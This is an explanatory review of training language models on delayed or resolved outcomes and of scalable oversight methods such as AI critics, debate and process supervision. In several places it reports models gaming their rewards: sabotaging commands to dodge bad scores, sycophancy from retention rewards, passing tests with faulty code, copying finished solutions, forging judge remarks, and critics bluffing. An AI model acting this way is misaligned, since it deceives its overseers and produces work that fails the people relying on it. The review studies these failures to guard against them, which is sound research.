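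Cursor's training uses slightly later evidence, usually from within an hour. In a live test, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and that users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so it began giving broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers caught both problems and changed the reward. Any system that trains on outcomes runs this risk if the model can avoid a bad score by producing no outcome.

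Advertising has the clearest commercial measure. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write advertisements using past click rates. They compared old advertisements that differed only in their text, and the clicks came from thousands of people who didn't know they were rating anything. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the model's users got 6.7 per cent more clicks per view than those using a model trained to imitate good advertisements. The reward model learned from text that people had already written, so the developers didn't have to wait for results from the model they were training. But clicks are still a surrogate, because advertisers mostly want sales, which Jiang and colleagues found too rare to train on.

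The closest 2026 example to an assistant trained on delayed outcomes is Ash, a mental health chatbot. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict 39 things users might do after a reply, including returning within a certain number of days. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by the predicted chance of return raised predicted retention less than half as much as choosing them by a mixture of 26 signals, such as whether the user gained an insight. This is because a single reply has too little effect on whether someone returns days later. They then trained a chatbot on the mixture and report that it significantly improved long-term retention among real users.

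Retention is a real outcome, but users can keep returning without getting better. In the simulations, rewarding only users' agreement achieved 95 per cent of the mixture's gain in predicted retention. Rewarding signs of a good relationship with the chatbot also led users to write shorter messages and mention less distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. A developer who waited to see which users returned could therefore still train a sycophantic chatbot. Zhu and colleagues would have liked to use changes in depression symptoms, but questionnaires burden users, and the people who complete them may differ from those who drop out.

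As of December 2026, there seems to be no published case of a developer training a general assistant on real users' outcomes that took months to emerge. Models that forecast public events are a partial exception, because they can learn from questions whose answers are already known. Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using signals such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals, but somebody would still have to collect that data.

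Developers may not need to retrain a model to use late results. *Learning on the Job* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and gives it a memory of earlier tasks. After each task, the model receives feedback, which can be as simple as whether the final result was correct. In principle, a developer could give this memory to the next model, so a result that arrived after the old model was replaced could still be used.

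## What does training on resolved questions achieve?

Training on resolved questions makes language models better at forecasting public events, mainly because they learn to give more realistic probabilities. Developers avoid waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened but that the model has never read about. There is very little evidence on whether the skill carries over to advice or research plans, where often no later event shows whether the model was right.

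### How a model can forecast the past

A language model's knowledge stops when its training data end. An event from the following month is history to the developer but still the future to the model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, use this difference in five steps:

1. They pick a date and collect news articles published before it.
2. They generate a yes-or-no question about something that may happen soon afterwards.
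3. The model reads the articles, reasons about them and gives a probability. It does this four times.
4. A second model reads later news and decides what happened.
5. Training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

If the four forecasts are 30, 50, 60 and 80 per cent, training favours the last two when the event happens and the first two when it doesn't. A single question therefore teaches the model little, but over thousands of questions the upward and downward pushes should balance once the model's probabilities are about right.

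These outcomes really happened, unlike the simulated ones in the shopping study. Nobody rates the forecasts. A confident tone can lead a person to rate a chatbot higher, but here the second model is not given the forecast, so tone cannot affect the score.

### Why honest probabilities score best

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the true chance is p and the model forecasts q, the average score is

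p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part of the right-hand side is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second part is a penalty for forecasting anything other than the true chance. When that chance is 60 per cent, a forecast of 60 per cent costs 0.24 on average and a forecast of 90 per cent costs 0.33. Many other scores lack this property. If a developer used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the model would do best by claiming to be certain:

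| Forecast when the true chance is 60% | Average Brier score | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty in this way a *proper scoring rule*. Turtel and colleagues train on another one, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

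The Brier score gives little weight to rare events, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A forecaster who always says 5 per cent for events that each have a 5 per cent chance averages 0.0475, so even perfect foresight would lower the score by only that much per question. Improving from 0.25 to 0.20 on questions with even odds would lower it by slightly more. Training on this score therefore does little to teach a model about unlikely disasters, which may be what people asking for advice most need to hear about.

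### Four trained forecasters

Three other teams have trained forecasting models in broadly the same way. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model called OpenForecaster on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, which required it to give a name as well as a probability. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model that searches the web for its own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, also trained a model to search, and had it forecast each event on several dates before it resolved.

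| Study | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Compared with | Brier score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 5,120 generated from news | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 before training | 0.179 |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | About 52,000 generated from news and 2,000 from Metaculus | 302 generated from news | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Better than gpt-oss-120b |
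| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 2,113 from Polymarket | 265 from Polymarket | 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.254 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | 1,028 Polymarket events, most on several dates | 230 events, most on several dates | 0.731 before training | 0.626 |

The last row uses a different scale. Ye and colleagues sum the squared errors across all possible outcomes, so a 50/50 forecast on a question with two outcomes scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

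The first row shows an improvement of 27 per cent. On 500 questions that Turtel and colleagues generated, the improvement was about 19 per cent. On both sets, the trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. But the model started from a poor score, since anyone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The model may have improved more by correcting its confidence than by learning to predict which events would happen. On the Metaculus questions, its probabilities were off by an average of 22 percentage points before training and 10 afterwards. Fully correcting a 22-point error would improve the Brier score by at least about 0.05, and the total improvement was 0.07.

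All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of data generation, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published their training data and the trained model, so other researchers can check the result.

The lead in *Do Your Own Research* is too small to mean much, because a single event turning out differently could have reversed the ranking. Over 265 questions, a lead of 0.002 adds up to 0.53 points. On a question where the trained model forecasts 80 per cent and Claude forecasts 50, the trained model gains 0.21 points on Claude if the event happens and loses 0.39 if it does not. That is a swing of 0.60 points, more than the entire lead.

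Both models also did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50 per cent. However, Afifi and colleagues had removed the questions on which Polymarket's traders were already nearly certain, and the traders scored 0.189 on the rest. When the models could look up the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat that price. Training did help in other ways. It cut the model's calibration error by about 31 per cent, and the model gave a forecast almost every time, up from 79 per cent of the time before.

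The evidence for AlphaBet is stronger, because the plausible ranges for the scores before and after training do not overlap. To find where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, and the trained model scored about 0.06 better. They then gave the same reader the articles each model had found, and the trained model's articles improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, not from finding better evidence. Polymarket's traders still forecast better than every model in the main comparison.

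Forecasting each event on several dates made good use of scarce outcomes. The trained model scored 0.668 with one date per event and 0.626 with several (lower is better). The improvement was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

### Waiting one day

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on questions that should resolve the next day. At 8 p.m. each day, the system collects 500 questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. The model searches the web and gives its probabilities. At 8.30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates Brier scores and updates the model. The answers cannot leak to the model because nobody knows them when it makes its forecasts.

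After eight days, three small models had generally become more accurate and better calibrated. Han and colleagues compared all the daily versions on a single batch of 500 questions. Questions from one day can depend on the same weather or market movements, so this is weaker evidence than 500 unrelated questions would provide.

The system discarded about 36 per cent of the questions because it could not find an answer on time. Some websites published their results late, and some events were cancelled or postponed. If the system drops the question whenever a parliament postpones a vote, the model never learns how often that happens.

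### Which questions resolve in time

A deadline can distort the training data even more when one answer can be known sooner than the other. Suppose a developer asks whether each of 100 young companies will close within a year, and 20 of them will, spread evenly over the year. After three months, five have closed and the other 95 questions are still open, because nobody can answer "no" until the year is over. If the developer trains on the questions resolved by then, the data will contain only companies that closed.

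Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published tests. Suppose a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A model can infer from a 2025 test date that the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known collection had resolved early in this way, and at least 10 per cent of those in another were trivial for a similar reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

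Questions generated from news have a further bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. Journalists also rarely cover companies that have closed, so a developer working from later articles would rarely generate a question about those companies' sales.

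Even a perfectly balanced set of questions that resolve quickly and publicly leaves out most of what people ask an AI. Anyone can check a prediction about temperatures or prices on a known date, but it may take years to become clear whether someone was right to leave their job, and then only to that person.

### When the future leaks in

Many developers let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such date filters with 393 resolved questions. For 71 per cent of the questions, Google's filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff. For 41 per cent, a page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81 and 55 per cent.

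One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a database that was first published in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, because its owners had kept updating it. In a test on 93 questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained major leaks.

Sometimes the order of search results alone hints at what happened later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic, featured prominently. The model's original training data may also have covered the event. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore information from after the cutoff does not work, because models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge that includes.

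Leaked answers inflate test scores and can also harm training. More than 40 per cent of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained their own answer. Training the model without removing these leaks made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for giveaways. The researchers removed the leaks and took evidence only from fixed monthly copies of news sites, using articles published at least a month before each question resolved.

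They also waited until after April 2025 to start testing, because Qwen3 came out that month and its developers give no official knowledge cutoff. Turtel and colleagues also used Qwen3, but their test questions start in February 2025, so the model's original training data may include some of the outcomes. The model probably retained few of them, since before Turtel and colleagues trained it, its forecasts were hardly better than a constant 50 per cent.

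### Forecasts pushed to extremes

A common technical step can undo the Brier score's incentive for honest forecasts. Without that step, if many events each have a 60 per cent chance of happening and a model's forecasts are all close to 60 per cent, training leaves the forecasts where they are. Each event that happens pushes them up with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and each one that doesn't pushes them down with a strength proportional to 0.6. Over 100 events, 60 of which happen, the upward pushes total 60 × 0.4 = 24 and the downward pushes total 40 × 0.6 = 24, so they cancel out.

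All the forecasters described here learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. Standard GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. When the forecasts are close together, this makes every update about equally strong. If 60 of 100 similar questions resolve yes, the 60 upward updates outweigh the 40 downward ones, and the forecasts drift towards 100 per cent.

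Ye and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and confirm it in experiments. Dividing by the standard deviation made their model's probabilities too extreme but barely changed how often the outcome it rated most likely was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye, Turtel, Chandak and their respective colleagues all leave out the division.

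Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that training a model on the same questions too many times can also push its probabilities toward 0% or 100%, which suggests that it is no longer weighing the evidence. Stopping the training earlier helps.

Even if the training has no flaws, a developer can encourage extreme forecasts by testing many models and keeping the one that scores best. For example, many political questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election. A model that treated one candidate's victory as certain had about an even chance of doing very well on all of them, so the model with the best score may just have been lucky.

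### Learning from a single outcome

A single outcome is a very noisy estimate of an event's probability. If an event had a 60 per cent chance, the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, is 40 or 60 points away from it. A prediction-market price that is typically wrong by 10 points would be much closer. But the noise in outcomes averages out over similar events, while an error shared by all the prices does not. With about 24 similar events, the average outcome is typically within 10 points of the true chance, and with more events it becomes more accurate than the price.

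Lee and colleagues therefore suggest relying on market prices for rare kinds of event and on outcomes for common ones. They describe an earlier study that combined the two. If the price was 60 per cent and the event happened, any forecast between 60 and 75 per cent counted as correct. Training on prices alone would make it hard for a model to beat the market, and the model would presumably also learn the market's mistakes, such as Kalshi's overcautious political prices.

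Noise in outcomes affects a model's reasoning as well as its probabilities. A forecast of 90 per cent scores very well if the event happens, even if the argument for it was bad. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises them.

### When the answer arrives in seconds

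In mathematics and programming, developers often don't have to wait for events to settle a question. A computer can compare a model's final answer with a known one, or run a program's tests, and give a *verifiable reward* within seconds or minutes, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answers don't depend on future events, so no information about those events can leak to the model, and luck has very little effect on the reward.

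*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that calibration can therefore get worse even as accuracy improves. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward. The same guess then earns an average of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 if the model states 10 per cent confidence, and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 if it states 100 per cent.

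An average reward of 0.01 for an honest guess gives a model little incentive to guess. When Chandak and colleagues used this scoring method for their news questions, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. They then added a point for every correct answer, which raises the average reward for the honest guess to 0.11. The model still earns the most on average by stating its true confidence. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 per cent, and accuracy improved.

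A more basic problem is that a check covers only part of what people want. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR examined 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready for the project to accept. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a passing attempt, a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

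In the later study in which maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, METR checked whether the maintainers were too strict. It showed them human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without saying who had written them. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these. Even after adjusting for this, the AI's success rate was about 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

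Some of the code was rejected only for poor style, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem. OpenAI has pointed out that tests can also be too strict, but METR found this for only one of the 27 problems it checked.

A model can also pass a test by cheating. In several of the 2025 runs, METR's agent found the human programmer's finished solution on the code-sharing site GitHub. METR noticed and excluded those runs, but an automatic reward would have given them full marks. The agent could not see the tests, so it could not write code that handled only the tested cases. Wen and colleagues' programming model, by contrast, had learned to pass simple tests with faulty code.

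The usual check in mathematics looks only at the final answer. This leaves a similar gap, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A computer-checked proof closes this gap.

### Does the skill carry over?

Chandak and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether better calibration carries over to other kinds of question. After training OpenForecaster on news events, they gave it three well-known sets of questions unrelated to forecasting: short factual questions, difficult science questions and exam questions from many subjects. Its confidence matched its accuracy better than before on all three. They suggest that such a model could answer "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10 per cent. That would make it more honest, but all of these questions have answer keys, so the result shows only that calibration can carry over from one kind of checkable question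 to another.

Training on resolved questions does not always improve forecasts. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve OpenForecaster's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final version also trained on 2,000 of those. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to GLM-4.5-Air, its score (lower is better) got slightly worse on one set of events, from 0.731 to 0.765, and slightly better on another, from 0.612 to 0.583. Either change could be due to chance. Han and colleagues trained models only on yes-or-no questions, and the models also improved at multiple-choice and numerical ones, in a test that lasted five days and used at most 50 questions a day.

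Before a forecast resolves, researchers can still check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. For example, the chance that something happens by 2027 cannot be higher than the chance that it happens by 2028. Chandak and colleagues tested forecasts about events up to 2028 and found that training reduced such contradictions by 44 per cent on one measure and 19 per cent on another. This is encouraging, but a model's forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong.

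For research, developers can train models on ideas that somebody has already tested. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses pairs of ideas whose results are known, so the model can learn which ones worked. At first the model gamed the reward and left its reasoning unfinished, so the researchers had to train it on examples of complete reasoning before using reinforcement learning. Because the training covers only tested ideas, it can't teach a model which untested ideas would have worked.

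Advice is harder still, because it requires knowing what would happen if a person acted differently. A model might forecast bankruptcies well by learning that companies that cut staff often go bankrupt, without learning whether cutting staff would help a struggling company. An adviser can also influence the outcome it is scored on, which is one reason some safety researchers oppose rewarding models for distant outcomes.

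No published experiment seems to have trained a model on resolved forecasts and then tested whether it gives better advice or flatters people less. A model could give honest odds on an election and still tell a user that a weak business plan is brilliant. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts, the kind most like advice, because it is unclear how to grade them.

Lee and colleagues propose a way to train on questions that never resolve cleanly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. A model would make a forecast using only early information, and training would move that forecast towards a later judgment made with more evidence. This could work where better evidence emerges over time. But if the people making the later judgment still overrate ChatGPT's effect on education, the model will learn to predict their mistake.

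## Can assisted evaluation reveal the truth before the outcome does?

Assisted evaluation can reveal some of what an outcome would show, mainly flaws already in the work that a rater would miss alone. It cannot reveal facts that depend on later events, and some kinds of help make raters more likely to accept a mistake. Researchers call assisted evaluation *scalable oversight* because it is meant to keep human judgment useful as AI systems become more capable than the people who check them.

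The AI research ideas in the Stanford studies had both kinds of problem. A good critic might have pointed out the missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements on the first day, but nobody could have known for certain whether a new way of prompting a model would work without trying it.

### A second opinion from an AI critic

In the simplest method, a model answers a question, a second model lists the faults it finds in the answer, and a judge reads both before deciding whether the answer is good. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early test in which people who read AI critiques of summaries found about 50 per cent more flaws than they did unassisted.

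*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and visual puzzles, where a computer could check the judge's verdict. A stronger model wrote each solution and a weaker one judged it. The judge's score, out of 100, averaged how well it recognised correct answers and how well it recognised wrong ones. In the baseline, the judge read only the solver's defence of its own answer. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for its mistake.

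The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. One judge that did not benefit, gpt-oss-20B, mostly stopped checking. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues examined, it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent with one. Letting the two sides reply to each other helped no more than a single critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

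People also rely on the help they are given. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini, and gave some of those people help from an AI fact-checker. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, it judged 60.5 per cent correctly, while people working alone judged 69 per cent correctly. Raters who saw the web searches and quotations it had collected, but not its conclusion, improved to 73.3 per cent. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did not improve significantly overall, because they did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong.

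When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest with the help of quotations, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. But the quotations no longer helped in a later round, when raters had more practice. In that round, seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were working alone.

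AI critics can check things that human reviewers don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. In one case, the AI found a problem in the raw code that might undermine the paper's core data, and a scientist remarked that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code". *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people who commented on a trial of AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI also valued the reviews for catching technical errors, but complained of nitpicking and misreadings.

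Critics are least reliable when finding a fault requires knowledge that isn't in the work itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude found five textbook bugs every time, but detection rates for bugs that required domain knowledge ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. In one function, the planted bug was the wrong interpolation method. In all five reviews, the AI commented on a different issue and declared the code correct, which would have reassured anyone relying on it.

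A shared critique can also make raters agree without making them right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If the critique was mistaken, all four readers may share its error.

### Two models argue before a judge

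In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two copies of a model defend different answers and attack each other's arguments. A judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so honest debaters would win more often.

Early results on debate depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge did not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about a story the judge could not read, and debate helped. A study led by Zachary Kenton the same year removed that advantage and found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

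Carro and colleagues ran their own test with pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known technology such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, and each person judged a single debate. In the baseline, one copy argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and replied to the judge's questions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by judges.

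| Judge | Help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's improvement after a debate is unlikely to be luck, but the comparison with a single advocate is weaker than it looks. The people who judged debates happened to start 10 points lower, and with only 80 to 90 people in each group, the difference between the two final figures could easily be due to chance. Debate also did better in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where it raised people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single advocate lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

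Combining people's votes improved accuracy more than debate alone. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes and gave confident voters more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent afterwards. Group discussion of the debate did not improve accuracy further.

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 might be chance, but the fall for Gemma is too large to be. Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose correctly 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards, so hearing both sides did not help it overcome the false belief.

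A debater can also win votes with style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early fact chosen to bias how people read the rest. These tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study used only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary trick would have less effect. But training would select for effective tricks in much the same way.

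The best evidence on training comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The judge saw only the solution in the baseline, but in the debate version it also saw a critic's argument that the solution was wrong before giving its verdict. The Gemini model served as both solver and critic. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

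Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and it did this almost every time by 60 per cent of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The critic's gain of about two points is modest, but the steadiness is valuable because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

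In early trials of the method, the critic had no word limit and won almost every debate by writing at great length, which swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

### Checking the steps

Somebody who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so only a check of the steps would catch the mistake. In *process supervision*, people mark each step of many solutions as right or wrong. Developers use these marks to train a *process reward model*, which scores the steps of new solutions, and then train the main model on those scores.

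According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier studies found that feedback on steps works substantially better than feedback on results, because it locates the mistake. But marking steps is expensive, and it is hard in subjects like business planning, where an intermediate step rarely has an agreed right answer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics.

A model in training can also learn to fool a process reward model, as it can other judges. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts these reward models, which can be biased and badly calibrated, with checks of the final answer, which are reliable but don't show which steps helped. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that tests each step against rules declared in advance, which avoids the bias where such rules exist. The paper notes that when AI agents act in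 the world, people often have to estimate whether an action was right from its eventual outcome. In those cases, checking the steps still depends on knowing the outcome.

Asking a model to lay out its steps is not enough to help a judge. When Kenton and colleagues made the solver number its steps, accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly. Training the checker seems more promising. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model only for correctly judging whether final answers were right, and the model also got better at finding faulty steps. A developer with many answers already known to be right or wrong may therefore not need people to label every step.

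### The critic as a trader

Like a trader who bets against an overpriced share, a critic rewarded for finding flaws gains by exposing an error that others have missed. But a trader who can hold the bet until a settlement date gets paid according to what the share turns out to be worth, while the critic's reward in Kenton and colleagues' debates depends on the judge's decision.

The judge there gives eight verdicts on each solution, and the critic's reward is the fraction that reject it. Suppose a solution is wrong, and the judge rejects it in two verdicts after reading an accurate account of the error but in five after reading a bluff about an imaginary one. The accurate account earns 0.25 and the bluff earns 0.625, so training makes accurate accounts rarer and bluffs more common. The accurate critic is like a fund that loses its clients before prices recover, but it is worse off in one respect,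 because no later event proves it right.

This parallel is an inference from how the reward works, and no study seems to have tested it directly. Some of Kenton and colleagues' results fit it. Their critic learned to classify solutions accurately when trained on the correct answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations and made false accusations. Still, debate improved the solver, so accurate criticism presumably earned reward often enough to be useful.

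Some designs would reduce the penalty for being right but unpersuasive, but telling the critic to be honest would not. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, the reward for winning overrode the instruction. Letting the solver answer the critic helped when the judge was weak, although the solver then started using capital letters and making accusations too. A developer could instead reward critics according to the correct answer on questions that are already settled, and hope that they behave the same way on open ones. For a sample of open questions, the developer could also withhold part of the critic's reward until the outcome is known.

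*Prover–estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, comes closest to a market. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe how it works:

1. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims.
2. Another model, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong.
4. The models repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a trusted checker to settle.
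5. The estimator loses points according to its Brier score.

The prover's choice in the third step is like a bet against wrong odds, which the checker settles within minutes. The design also counters the old debating trick of hiding a flaw in a part of the argument that is too hard for anyone to refute. Its guarantees assume, among other things, that small errors about the parts do not add up to a large error about the whole, and that both models play close to their best.

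Guan and Hou tried it on questions about long passages, using two models with one billion parameters each, but it failed. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that carried no information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size alone does not explain the failure, but an experiment with models that small is weak evidence about how current models would behave.

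### Testing oversight where somebody knows the answer

Before relying on an oversight method for open questions, researchers can test it on questions whose answers they know but the judges do not. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) built on a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra had suggested in 2021. Sandwiching uses a model whose ability at a task lies between that of non-experts, who cannot do it reliably, and experts, who can. The non-experts use the model and the oversight method without expert help, and the experts then assess the result.

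Suppose non-experts judge 60 per cent of answers correctly on their own and 75 per cent with the method, while experts judge 90 per cent correctly. The method has closed half of the gap between non-experts and experts. By the same calculation, debate in Kenton and colleagues' experiment closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers.

In Bowman and colleagues' first trial, people answered two sets of difficult questions just by chatting with a model, which worked surprisingly well, though imperfectly. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who want a piece of software but cannot fully specify it. An expert then scores how well the resulting document matches what they had in mind. *FindTheFlaws* provides solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so a researcher can check whether a critic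 found the real flaw or only guessed that there was one.

The AI must not know the answer either. If it does, a good result may show only that it can pass on what it knows. To test this fairly with forecasts, researchers could take questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, ask people to judge AI forecasts with and without critiques, and compare both sets of judgments with what happened. With research proposals, they could show new reviewers an AI critique of each proposal before anybody runs the experiments. A useful critique should bring these reviewers' scores closer to those that reviewers give once the results are in. Neither kind of test seems to have been published.

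Sandwiching can only test a method on questions that experts or outcomes can settle. A method that works on those questions might fail on harder ones, where the AI may make different kinds of mistakes.

### Questions that never resolve

For some questions, such as whether a past policy was wise, no settling event will ever come. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, suggest paying forecasters according to a later, better-informed forecast instead. People give their probabilities one after another. After each report, the market closes with some fixed chance, and everyone except a few people is paid by comparison with the last forecast. With p for a person's forecast and q for the last one, the payment depends on

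q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p).

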